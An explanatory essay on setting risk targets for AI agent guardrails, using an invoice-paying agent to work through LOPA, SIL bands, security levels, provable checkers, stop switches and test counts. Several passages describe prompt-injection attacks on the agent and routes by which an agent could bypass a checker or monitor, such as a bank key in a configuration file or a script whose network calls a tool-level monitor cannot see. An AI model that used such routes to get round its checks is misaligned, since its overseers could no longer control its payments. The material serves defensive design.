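*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis. British industry and regulatory specialists wrote the report after Buncefield, and it lists mistakes that HSE found in early LOPA studies of tank overflows. Some analysts were too optimistic about human error or counted human checks twice. Others applied a risk target meant for all hazards to a single event. The invoice company would make this last mistake if it allowed the full €25,000 for fraud when that sum also had to cover duplicate payments and leaked bank details. Fraud could account for only part of the sum, so the target would need to be stricter.

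For AI guardrails, the probabilities are often little more than assumptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to three protective layers on a care robot, and presents them as illustrative. Alongside the 0.95 figure, it cites a tool that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in a benchmark. If the layer failed 10% of the time instead of 5%, twice as many failures would reach the next layer.

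The company also has to include routes that bypass a layer. Suppose that twice a year a fraudster persuades staff by telephone to add an account to the approved list. The payee check then lets the payment through every time, and only the clerk can stop it. The expected number of successes from this route alone is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 a year, twice the company's tolerance. Improving the payee check would not help, so the company would need a separate layer, such as calling the supplier back on a known number before anyone changes the list.

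Relaxing the target is sometimes easier than meeting it. Jahanian distinguishes preventive functions, which make an accident less likely, from mitigation functions, which make it less severe. The payment limit is a mitigation function. If the company lowered the limit back to €20,000 and still faced one attempt a day, the layers together could miss 1 in 292 attempts instead of 1 in 3,650. A person would then have to make the larger payments.

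### Misses per attempt and breakdowns per hour

Guardrails fail in two ways, and each needs its own measure. An injection filter can run normally and still miss certain emails, so its miss rate is a probability *per attempt*. The payee check can work correctly until a faulty software update disables it, after which every attack succeeds until someone repairs the check. The measure for this kind of failure is how often the check breaks down, as a rate *per hour*.

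If the payee check is the only safeguard and fails only by breaking down, the first attempt after a breakdown gets through, usually within a day. The company can tolerate one such event in ten years, or 87,600 hours, so the check can break down at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. This rate is just above the upper limit of the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁵.

A miss rate of 1 in 3,650 is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in the SIL 3 band on the scale for functions needed rarely. The same tolerance for loss can therefore correspond to SIL 3 or to no SIL, depending on the scale. The invoice agent faces demands far too often for the "rare" scale, so rating it SIL 3 would be wrong under IEC 61508. But IEC 61511 allows either measure for functions that face more than one demand a year without acting continuously, and *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen,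 Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) points out that the standard gives no guidance on which to choose. In the paper's example of a gas flare system, raising demand from 2 to 20 times a year lowers the permitted probability of failure from 0.005 to 0.0005, which moves the function from SIL 2 to SIL 3, while the permitted number of failures per hour stays the same.

The per-hour figure assumes that each breakdown of the check causes one accident and that people then repair it. Analog Devices, a chip maker, explains that hazardous events cannot occur more often than the safety function's undetected dangerous failures, which is true under that assumption. The assumption is safer in a chemical plant, where an explosion gets noticed, than in an accounts department, where a misdirected payment may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains. If that takes 30 days, one breakdown loses the company 30 payments.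 To keep the same average loss, the check may break down only once in 300 years, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

The clerk reduces the risk tenfold only if the first refusal leads to a repair of the payee check. If the check has broken down and the clerk refuses bad payments one by one without telling anyone, a bad payment will get through after about ten days, because the clerk misses one in ten.

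Frequent testing makes breakdowns much less harmful. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that their flare system would need about 36 tests a year to handle 20 demands, and they warn that testing many times a year wears out equipment. Testing doesn't wear out software, so the invoice company could send a harmless test payment to an unlisted account every hour and stop the agent if the payment is accepted. A breakdown would then last half an hour on average, and the chance of an attempt arriving in that time would be about 1 in 48. The company could tolerate almost five breakdowns a year. But such a test would not reveal an injection filter's misses, because the filter is working as built when it misses an email.

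Many guardrails can fail in both ways. A classifier misses some malicious emails and also goes offline from time to time. If the harness keeps running without it, both kinds of failure let attacks through, so the company has to divide the tolerable frequency of successful attacks between them. If it allows one success in 20 years from each, a classifier that is the only guardrail may miss at most 1 attempt in 7,300.

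### Risk graphs and the car industry's levels

Some methods set a target without an explicit calculation. With a *risk graph*, analysts choose a category for each of four factors: the consequence of the event, how often and how long people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, and how likely the event is. They then read the SIL from a preset chart.

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, uses a similar method. Analysts rate severity, exposure and controllability, which is how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, the strictest of four automotive safety integrity levels, and each step down on any rating lowers the result by one level. Below ASIL A, the standard requires only ordinary quality management. A car maker can leave a function without an integrity level only after an analysis shows why.

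These methods are quick and don't require a company to put a price on an injury. They still depend on a tolerable level of risk, which whoever drew the chart assumed. The existing charts are for physical injury, so a company could not apply one directly to wrongful payments. Controllability also means something different for an agent. A driver may have a second or two to brake, while the clerk may have a day to recall a payment or no chance at all, depending on the bank.

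### Who decides what is tolerable

In established industries, the company that profits from a risk usually does not set the limit alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

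AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra protection once a model can do certain dangerous things. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a proxy for risk, since it leaves out how likely the harm is and many factors that affect it, such as who the attackers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework refers to "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk without defining them. It recommends that the developer state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, since the developer operates with some tolerance anyway.

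Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see this as both a political and a technical problem. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide what is acceptable, although they have an interest in selling the product. The companies also borrow terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, without the numerical thresholds such an argument is supposed to meet.

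AI developers can test what a model is able to do, but the likelihood of harm is harder to estimate because it depends on millions of users and on events that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that historical data are sparse or absent for rare, severe harms, and that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision. This difficulty is a reasonable defence for AI developers, but a much weaker one for a company that uses an agent for one task. The invoice company knows how many payments it makes, how large they are and how often fraudsters have tried to defraud it.

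Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, where strangers may die. A company that risks only its own money can reasonably set its own tolerance, based on what it can lose without endangering the business. But the invoice agent also handles suppliers' bank details, and a small supplier could go bankrupt while waiting for a payment that went to a fraudster. The company should not decide alone how much risk to suppliers is acceptable. Suppliers could negotiate a limit in their contracts, or a regulator could set one.

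For a company that has never written down a tolerance, a useful starting point is to require that the agent cause no more loss than the people it replaces. European transport regulation has a comparable principle, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than existing ones. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Their objection is partly right here, since one clerk's mistake usually affects one invoice, while a faulty agent may repeat its mistake on hundreds. The company can account for this repetition by comparing total losses instead of error rates.

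### How often attacks will come

Chemical plants estimate the frequency of initiating events from records of faulty gauges and human slips. Attackers are different because they choose when to act and respond to what they find. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, define total risk as the sum of frequency times consequence over all possible harmful events. They argue that calculating this sum is impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list all the events or estimate their probabilities, particularly when adversaries adapt.

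A formula alone does not solve this problem. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) scores residual risk by multiplying the frequency of a threat by four other factors, including severity, and dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is calculated from a model in which the system moves between states such as "compromised", "detected" and "catastrophic". For a simulated warehouse robot, the controls reduce the probability that a compromise leads to catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%. The calculation makes the effect of the controls explicit, but someone still has to supply the threat frequency. The robot's final score is 2,563,283, which cannot be checked against a tolerable loss because the scores are not calibrated to money or physical harm. Karim and colleagues recommend using the scores only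 for comparison.

The invoice company can do better with a worst-case bound. The agent handles about 12,000 invoices a year, so if each invoice can trigger only one payment, it cannot attempt more than 12,000 wrongful payments a year. If every one were a €250,000 fraud, the layers together could miss no more than 1 in 120,000. That assumption is far too pessimistic as a forecast, but a payee check that meets the resulting target will remain adequate however often fraudsters target the company.

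The company can also limit the frequency by design. For example, it could suspend the agent after any refused payment to an unlisted account until a person has looked at the invoice. An attacker then couldn't try a hundred variations in an afternoon. Suspensions would delay payments, and an attacker could trigger them deliberately to keep the agent out of action, but a delayed payment usually does much less harm than a stolen one.

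If the company has neither records nor a useful bound, it has to rely on expert estimates and leave a margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a safety margin for uncertainty about the risks, the assessment and the protective measures. The company should also record the number of attempts it assumed, so that someone can compare it with the audit log and recalculate the target if attacks increase.

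### Attacker strength instead of failure probability

Security engineers often specify which attackers a system must withstand. IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, has four *security levels* based on the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. The right-hand column below applies them loosely to the invoice agent.

| Security level | Protection against | Example for the invoice agent |
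|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations | A supplier's template contains text that the agent mistakes for a command |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A fraudster sends the same hidden command to thousands of companies |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation | A fraudster tests variations on a copy of the filter before sending one |
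| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extended resources, specialised skills and high motivation | A well-funded group also takes over a supplier's email system |

The main argument for this approach is that an average miss rate is a poor predictor of how a guardrail will perform against an attacker who chooses the input. If a filter misses one email in 1,000 and a fraudster finds that email, the fraudster can keep sending it and succeed every time. An engineer can't predict how many such attackers will appear next year, but can often describe what they would be able to do. IEC 62443 also separates the security level a system needs from the level its components can provide and the level the installed system achieves, which keeps requirements distinct from evidence.

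But a security level can't go into the LOPA formula, and the company can't use it to estimate how much money it will lose or whether adding a clerk is worth the salary. It also doesn't cover an agent that misreads an account number on a genuine invoice, since no attacker is involved. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. A payment to a fraudster involves both, because an outsider manipulates the agent and the agent then causes the loss.

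The two approaches work better together. A target for the injection filter could be to miss no more than 1 in 20 attempts by fraudsters who each have a copy of the filter and 100 tries. The probability then applies to attackers of a stated strength, so a tester knows what to simulate. The company still has to estimate how often such fraudsters will appear.

### Whether SILs suit AI

Once a company has a number, it could also assign a graded level like a SIL. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that equivalent standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could be a valuable research direction. Frontier developers already have graded levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but these depend mainly on what a model can do, while a SIL depends on the risk from a specific hazard. Feakins and colleagues argue that industry standards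 for individual hazards would make developers' methods and metrics clearer. A customer could then compare two suppliers' guardrails without having to work out what each supplier means by "robust".

They also acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs, citing John McDermid's 2001 paper "Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?" Standards prescribe more demanding development methods for higher SILs, but critics see little proof that these methods produce the failure rates attached to each level. Khlaaf similarly objects that measures developed for random hardware failures are technically infeasible for software and do not help find its design mistakes. For AI, she recommends assessing the hazards of the whole system and defining the exact conditions in which it may operate.

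The bands can also make a small difference look important. A breakdown rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour gets no SIL, while 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ is on the edge of SIL 1, even though the company would hardly notice the difference in its losses.

Gutfraind and Bier would rely less on probabilities. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields that reduce risk without requiring an estimate of it. Examples include safety margins, several different filters in sequence, and designs that switch to a safe state when something unusual happens. These strategies are attractive for AI agents because a company can lower the payment limit or make the agent stop on an error without waiting for data on attacks. In an earlier study of a system that answered questions from a knowledge base, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project.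 They had already considered or adopted another 31%. However, the study concerned false answers rather than attacks, and the percentages reflect the reviewers' judgement of the strategies' promise rather than measured reductions in harm.

Such strategies help a company decide what to build, but not when it has built enough. Two filters are better than one, but the company still needs to know whether two will keep its losses below €25,000 a year. Gutfraind and Bier consider qualitative strategies most useful where data are scarce, and expect a shift towards probabilities as data accumulate. A company whose invoice agent logs every attempt can begin that shift within months, at least for common kinds of fraud.

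For most office agents, a numerical target with stated conditions is probably more useful than a SIL. Engineers can design for a requirement such as "Miss no more than 1 in 365 attempts to pay an unlisted account, at up to one attempt a day", and testers can try to show that the guardrail fails it. A SIL adds requirements on the development process, which are worth the extra work when a failure could kill someone or when the target is too strict to confirm by testing alone.

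## Guardrails whose behaviour can be proved

The invoice company's payee check may miss at most 1 in 365 attempts to pay an unlisted account. Because the check is a symbolic guardrail, a developer can prove that the code never forwards such a payment, rather than estimate its miss rate from samples. That leaves the whole allowance for failures outside the proof, such as a fraudster's account on the approved list.

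### From tool call to verdict

A symbolic guardrail handles each tool call in the same way:

1. The agent writes a call, for example to pay €3,200 to a certain account.
2. A checker outside the model intercepts the call before it has any effect.
3. The checker looks up the facts that the policy depends on, such as the approved list and the payments already made.
4. It compares the call and these facts with the written rules.
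5. If the rules allow the call, the checker forwards it and updates its records. Otherwise it blocks the call and returns an error message, which the agent can use to try something else.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced what they believe to be the first general framework for enforcing custom rules on language-model agents as they run. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. Their example concerns a personal assistant that can send money. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The payee check takes the same form:

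```
rule refuse_unlisted_account
trigger   before pay_supplier(account, amount, invoice)
check     account is not on the approved list
enforce   refuse the payment and hold the invoice for a person
```

AgentSpec rules can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or make a language model reconsider. With the last option, ordinary code determines when the rule applies but the model's output determines what happens next, so the outcome is no longer predictable.

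In tests on simulated household tasks, AgentSpec rules blocked every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the result shows that rules work against known dangers. Rules that a language model wrote from examples caught 87% of risky code in new cases and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

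### How many requirements can become rules

Hong and colleagues studied how much of a realistic policy ordinary code can enforce. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% did not state requirements precisely enough to verify. They then analysed policies for an airline service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. The medical assistant's benchmark did not include a policy, so they generated one with language models.

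Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Nearly all of these needed only simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments against a database or requiring a fixed confirmation step. Only five required the checker to track the order of actions or the flow of information.

Finally, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the rules:

| Agent and model | Requirements that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Task success, without and with rules |
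|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% and 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% and 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% and 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% and 67% |

With the rules in place, violations fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined a violation and blocked it. The effect on task success is more informative, since the rules could have hindered the agents. Task success rose, and the gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants but not for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, because an agent that learns why a call failed can often find an acceptable alternative.

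The other 33 requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented information and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot reliably recognise an explicit request. A developer could replace this with a cruder rule that unlocks compensation only when the customer types the word "compensation". Code could enforce this rule, but it would frustrate customers who ask for "a refund for my trouble".

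### What a proof covers

For the payee check, a developer could prove the following statement:

*For every payment call that reaches the check, and for every possible approved list, if the check forwards the call, then the account in the call is on the list.*

Testers can try thousands of account numbers, but the proof covers every possible account number, including any that an attacker designs to confuse the code. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, verifies each logical step of the proof. The proved statement would also be true of a check that refused every payment, so the company needs separate evidence that legitimate payments get through.

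*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents, with a central checker written in Lean. The proofs cover the same functions that evaluate live calls, which avoids the risk that developers prove one version and run another. But the proofs depend on unproved components, including the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the checker, the Lean compiler, and the tools themselves.

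Even a perfect proof of the payee check would leave three questions open:

- Does the rule express what the company intended?
- Does every route to a payment pass through the check?
- Are the facts that the check reads true?

### Whether the rule matches the intention

Suppose a dishonest supplier on the approved list splits a false claim for €49,000 into ten invoices of €4,900. Each payment goes to an approved account and stays below the €5,000 threshold for human approval. The checker correctly allows all ten, and the clerk never sees them.

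To prevent this, the company needs a rule about the total:

```
rule review_supplier_total
trigger   before pay_supplier(account, amount, invoice)
check     amount + payments to this account since the last review > €5,000
enforce   hold the payment until a clerk approves it
```

This rule is easier to get wrong because it depends on earlier calls. Suppose the agent has paid a supplier €2,000 since the last review and then requests two payments of €2,900 at once. If the checker evaluates both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to €4,900, and the agent ends up paying €7,800 without a review. Agenra's proofs therefore assume that the checker handles one call at a time. The checker also deducts each use of a permission before the tool runs.

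Changes to a policy can also have surprising effects. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that may delete files A and B once each. Its first permission covers B and its second covers A. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then delete A again but cannot delete B.

Agenra can check whether a policy change preserves every legitimate sequence of actions. In a test with 51 changes, it approved all 21 that did and none of the other 30. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, raising an agent's limit from one email to two preserves everything the agent could do before, but also lets it send the second email that the original policy was meant to prevent.

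*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a written policy can miss. In a test of an agent that manages cloud infrastructure, the policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals. The other 7% complied with the policy. Only a further check stopped them, by comparing each proposal with the agent's stated reasons and the context it had seen.

### Whether every route passes the checker

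Security engineers call a checker of this kind a *reference monitor*. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists its three classical properties: every relevant action goes through it (*complete mediation*), the agent cannot tamper with it, and people can verify it. Complete mediation is a property of the whole system, so a proof about the checker's code cannot establish it.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) demonstrates that an action can take place through a second, direct route even though every mechanism on the normal route works correctly. The invoice agent might have several such routes. It could use a browser to log in to the bank's website, find the bank's access key in a configuration file, or add a line to a payment batch that the accounting software sends overnight.

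Developers can easily miss some of these routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a checker inside an operating system, originally claimed that it covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The author withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, of which the checker covered 43. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by listing families of actions, such as file changes, shell commands and network requests, with tests that try to bypass the checker in each family. It does not claim to protect any route that a system leaves uncovered.

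A checker can also operate lower in the system. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool level sees only the actions that an agent declares. If an agent declares that it is running a script, the monitor won't see the script contact the bank. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, so it can block a harmful step inside a script and let the rest continue. But a system call contains much less meaning than a tool call, so a monitor may see encrypted data going to the bank without being able to tell whose account the payment is for. When its preset rules don't cover a request, AgentBouncer also consults a language model, whose verdicts nobody can prove correct.

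For the invoice agent, the best solution is probably to control the bank's access key. If only the payee check holds the key and the agent cannot read it, most other routes to making a payment fail at the bank. The company still has to look for other keys, such as the one in the accounting software.

### Whether the facts are true

Agenra's checker can require the agent to take an email address from a designated company directory. If an attacker has altered the directory, the checker enforces its rule correctly and still lets the agent send a confidential report to the attacker. The payee check has the same weakness because it relies on the approved list, so the company has to protect and review that list as carefully as the code.

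A checker can also look up accurate information about a value the tool doesn't use. Suppose the payment call contains both a supplier's name and an account number. If the checker looks up the name but the bank uses only the number, an attacker can combine a trusted name with a false account. Agenra avoids this mismatch by having the agent refer to stored values instead of writing them out, so the checker retrieves the same values that the tool will use.

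He and Yu state similar conditions. Their guarantee assumes that every change to the system goes through their execution component and that the context used for the decision is complete. A company that adopts such a design has to show that both assumptions hold in its own systems.

#### When the facts are only probable

Some rules depend on facts that only a trained model can supply, such as whether a document contains confidential data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that calculates the highest probability of a violation that the available information allows.

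In their example, an agent removes confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends everything to an outside company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, removal fails with probability 0.1, and file B is confidential with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the events may be related. In the worst case, removal fails only when file A is confidential, and never when file B is. The probability of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would wrongly allow the action if it assumed independence. The error can be much larger. If the removal tool always misses a certain kind of data, running it twice leaves the risk at 0.1, but assuming independence would give 0.01.

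An exact worst-case calculation quickly becomes too slow, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that they prove can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. In a test on 197 sequences of computer commands with a risk limit of 50%, their method blocked every sequence whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, while a method that assumed independence blocked about 70% of them. The calculation took 0.2 seconds on average. But they generated the input probabilities at random and left out the most complex cases, so the test measures the quality of the calculation, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

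Their guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot make the trained models fail more often, which would be hard to defend for the invoice agent's injection filter, since fraudsters write the emails it reads. On long tasks, small uncertainties can also add up until the worst-case risk approaches 100% and the checker blocks everything.

### Stop switches and safe defaults

A stop switch looks like the simplest guardrail to get right, since its rule is "after someone presses stop, nothing more happens". Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, turned this expectation into four conditions that cover approvals, cancellations and time limits:

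- While a task waits for approval, none of the actions under control takes effect.
- If a person rejects an action, it never takes effect.
- When a task resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the operator sees that a task has been cancelled or has timed out, none of its remaining actions takes effect.

Khan tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and none met the full standard. Five let a person approve an action in advance, but all five paused only the part of the task awaiting approval. Suppose the invoice agent requests a €40,000 payment and a €4,000 payment to the same supplier in one step. The larger payment waits for the clerk, who recognises a fraud and rejects it, but the smaller one has already gone out.

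Of 1,200 runs with real models, 215 had a failure of this kind. It happened every time a model put an action in the same step as an approval request. The flaw did not appear in more natural customer service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time, but an attacker could trigger it with injected instructions. A company could therefore use a faulty approval gate for months without noticing.

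#### What a stop must be independent of

A stop switch should work even if the model does not respond to it and the agent's framework has crashed or is faulty. Khan proposes a small gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, detects repeats and blocks everything after a cancellation. Provided that no action could bypass it, the gate corrected all the failures he had measured and added about one millisecond per change.

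For the invoice company, an equivalent is to revoke the agent's access at the bank. Finance staff should be able to do this from an account the agent cannot use, over a connection that does not run through the agent's server. RCAN separates a robot's software safe-stop from its hardware system for the same reason.

#### How fast it must act

A stop has to take effect before the action becomes irreversible. Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent send 300 unnecessary payments an hour, averaging €2,000 each. If staff need half an hour to notice the fault and cut off the agent, it will have sent €300,000. A faster switch would barely help, because most of the delay comes from people noticing the problem.

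A limit of 20 payments an hour would reduce the loss in that half hour to €40,000, and would rarely affect an agent that handles about 50 invoices on a working day. The company could also hold each payment for an hour, so that a stop cancels every payment still waiting. *Kairos* uses this approach for changes to files, which it applies to a temporary copy until the monitor approves them. It cannot hold a request whose answer the agent needs immediately, and it has to tell the agent when an action is refused so that the agent does not continue as if the action had succeeded.

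#### What happens when nobody decides

A safe default decides what happens when the checker has crashed, the approved list is unavailable or the clerk does not answer. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, recommend refusing any action whose authorisation is ambiguous. They also recommend that when an agent shuts down, the system should cancel unfinished tool calls, revoke access and record anything it cannot undo, along with a plan for repairing the damage.

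A guardrail also needs a default for lost replies. If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, the agent cannot tell whether the bank received it. Agenra counts every attempt as used, even if the tool reports an error, so the agent cannot simply try again. For the invoice company, this would prevent duplicate payments but leave some invoices unpaid until a person checks with the bank.

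Refusing by default suits payments, but it would be a poor choice for an agent whose inaction is dangerous, such as one that controls a cooling system. That agent's designers would need a different safe state, perhaps a fixed cooling rate that does not depend on the agent.

#### How to test it

Khan's tests needed no language model. For each one, he wrote the smallest program that could reveal a particular failure, defined that failure in advance, and recorded exactly when the action took effect. The invoice company could do the same in its bank's test environment. It would press stop while some payments were queued, some were awaiting approval and some had been sent but not answered, then check whether the bank accepted any afterwards. It should also switch off the checker and confirm that payments stop. These tests need repeating whenever the framework is updated, because an update can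 change how the framework handles pauses.

Proof can supplement these tests. Khan verified a mathematical model of his gate's central logic, then compared the model with the running code over 12 million operations and found no differences. That comparison is strong evidence that the code matches the model, but not proof. No proof can show that staff will notice a fault within half an hour, so the company has to test that with unannounced drills.

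### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, few companies could afford to prove anything substantial about their software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. When language models first became useful for such work, an expert still had to direct them, a role that Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* compares to a project manager's.

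Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can keep trying until it finds a valid one. People don't have to read the proof, but they do have to read the statement it proves.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned these tests into formal statements and proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, according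 to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and repaired programs before proving them correct.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points in single-threaded programs, compiled for one type of processor and running in a simulated Linux environment. A proof that a program does not crash also does not show whether it pays the right supplier.

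Almost all software is required not to crash, and the fuzz tests already contained most of what Claude needed to state that requirement formally. But only the company knows what it wants from its payment policy. As Metz writes in *Cyber Defence*, someone must first specify how an application should behave.

A written rule about how software should behave can help an AI model find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 21 known bugs in which software broke such a rule. Claude found eight of them by attempting informal proofs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule. Part of the improvement probably came from being given a rule that the code broke, which also hinted at where to look.

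Proving a check as short as the invoice agent's was probably practical even before these advances. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof of a comparable financial rule, that every transaction a payment network accepts can cover its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the developers now expect that AI agents could do more than 95% of the work. The advances matter more for the code around the check, such as the software that reads account numbers from invoices and passes calls to the bank. They also make updates easier, because the company can have a model prove the check again whenever a developer changes it.

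## Guardrails that can only be measured

Suppose an approved supplier bills the company for 40 office chairs and delivers none. The account is on the list and the amount matches the purchase order, so the payee check correctly allows the payment. Stopping it requires a trained model or a person to judge whether the invoice is honest. No proof covers that judgement, so the company can find out how often it is wrong only by testing it on cases where the right answer is known.

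### Hazards that no rule describes

Code can compare the fields of an invoice, but fraud and deception depend on meaning and context. A supplier might routinely write "our bank details have changed", and an impostor can use the same words to commit fraud. The company could require a signed delivery note with every invoice, but then someone has to judge whether the note is genuine.

Some of these judgements are necessary only because people keep the relevant facts in prose. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a refund that an agent may issue while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager revokes it. Ordinary code can check the delegation if the company records it in a database, but a model or a person has to read the thread if the delegation is in an email.

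Consent is particularly hard to judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses staff examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

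Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that guardrails should judge an action's consequences, such as financial loss, instead of its wording. The guardrails they trained on simulated outcomes, including car crashes and bankruptcy, detected danger more reliably than guardrails trained on text labels. They also describe most current classifiers as brittle in new hazardous situations. This is a problem because developers use learned guardrails partly for hazards they can't foresee.

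### How many trials a target needs

If a guardrail misses a fraction p of bad cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent bad cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A guardrail that misses 1 in 100 has just under a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore gives 299 as the number of trials without a miss needed to keep the risk of wrongly certifying such a system below 5%. After n trials without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

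| Miss rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Where this rate matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Loosest rate within SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Loosest rate within SIL 2 |
| 1 in 365 | 1,092 | The invoice agent's target, if the clerk misses 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Loosest rate within SIL 3 |
| 1 in 3,650 | 10,933 | The invoice agent's target without the clerk |

The 95% confidence level applies to the test rather than to any particular guardrail. If a supplier tests twenty filters that each miss 1 in 100 bad cases, on average about one of them will catch 299 in a row by luck. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tried.

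Only bad cases count as trials of a guardrail's catch rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden commands from a coding agent. In an early test of 54 runs, the agent attempted a forbidden action only four times. The gate stopped all four, but this is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 40%. In a later test the gate stopped all 23 attempts, which raised the lower limit to 85%. The invoice agent faces about one serious attempt a day, so live use would take three years to supply 1,092 trials, and the company has to stage most of them.

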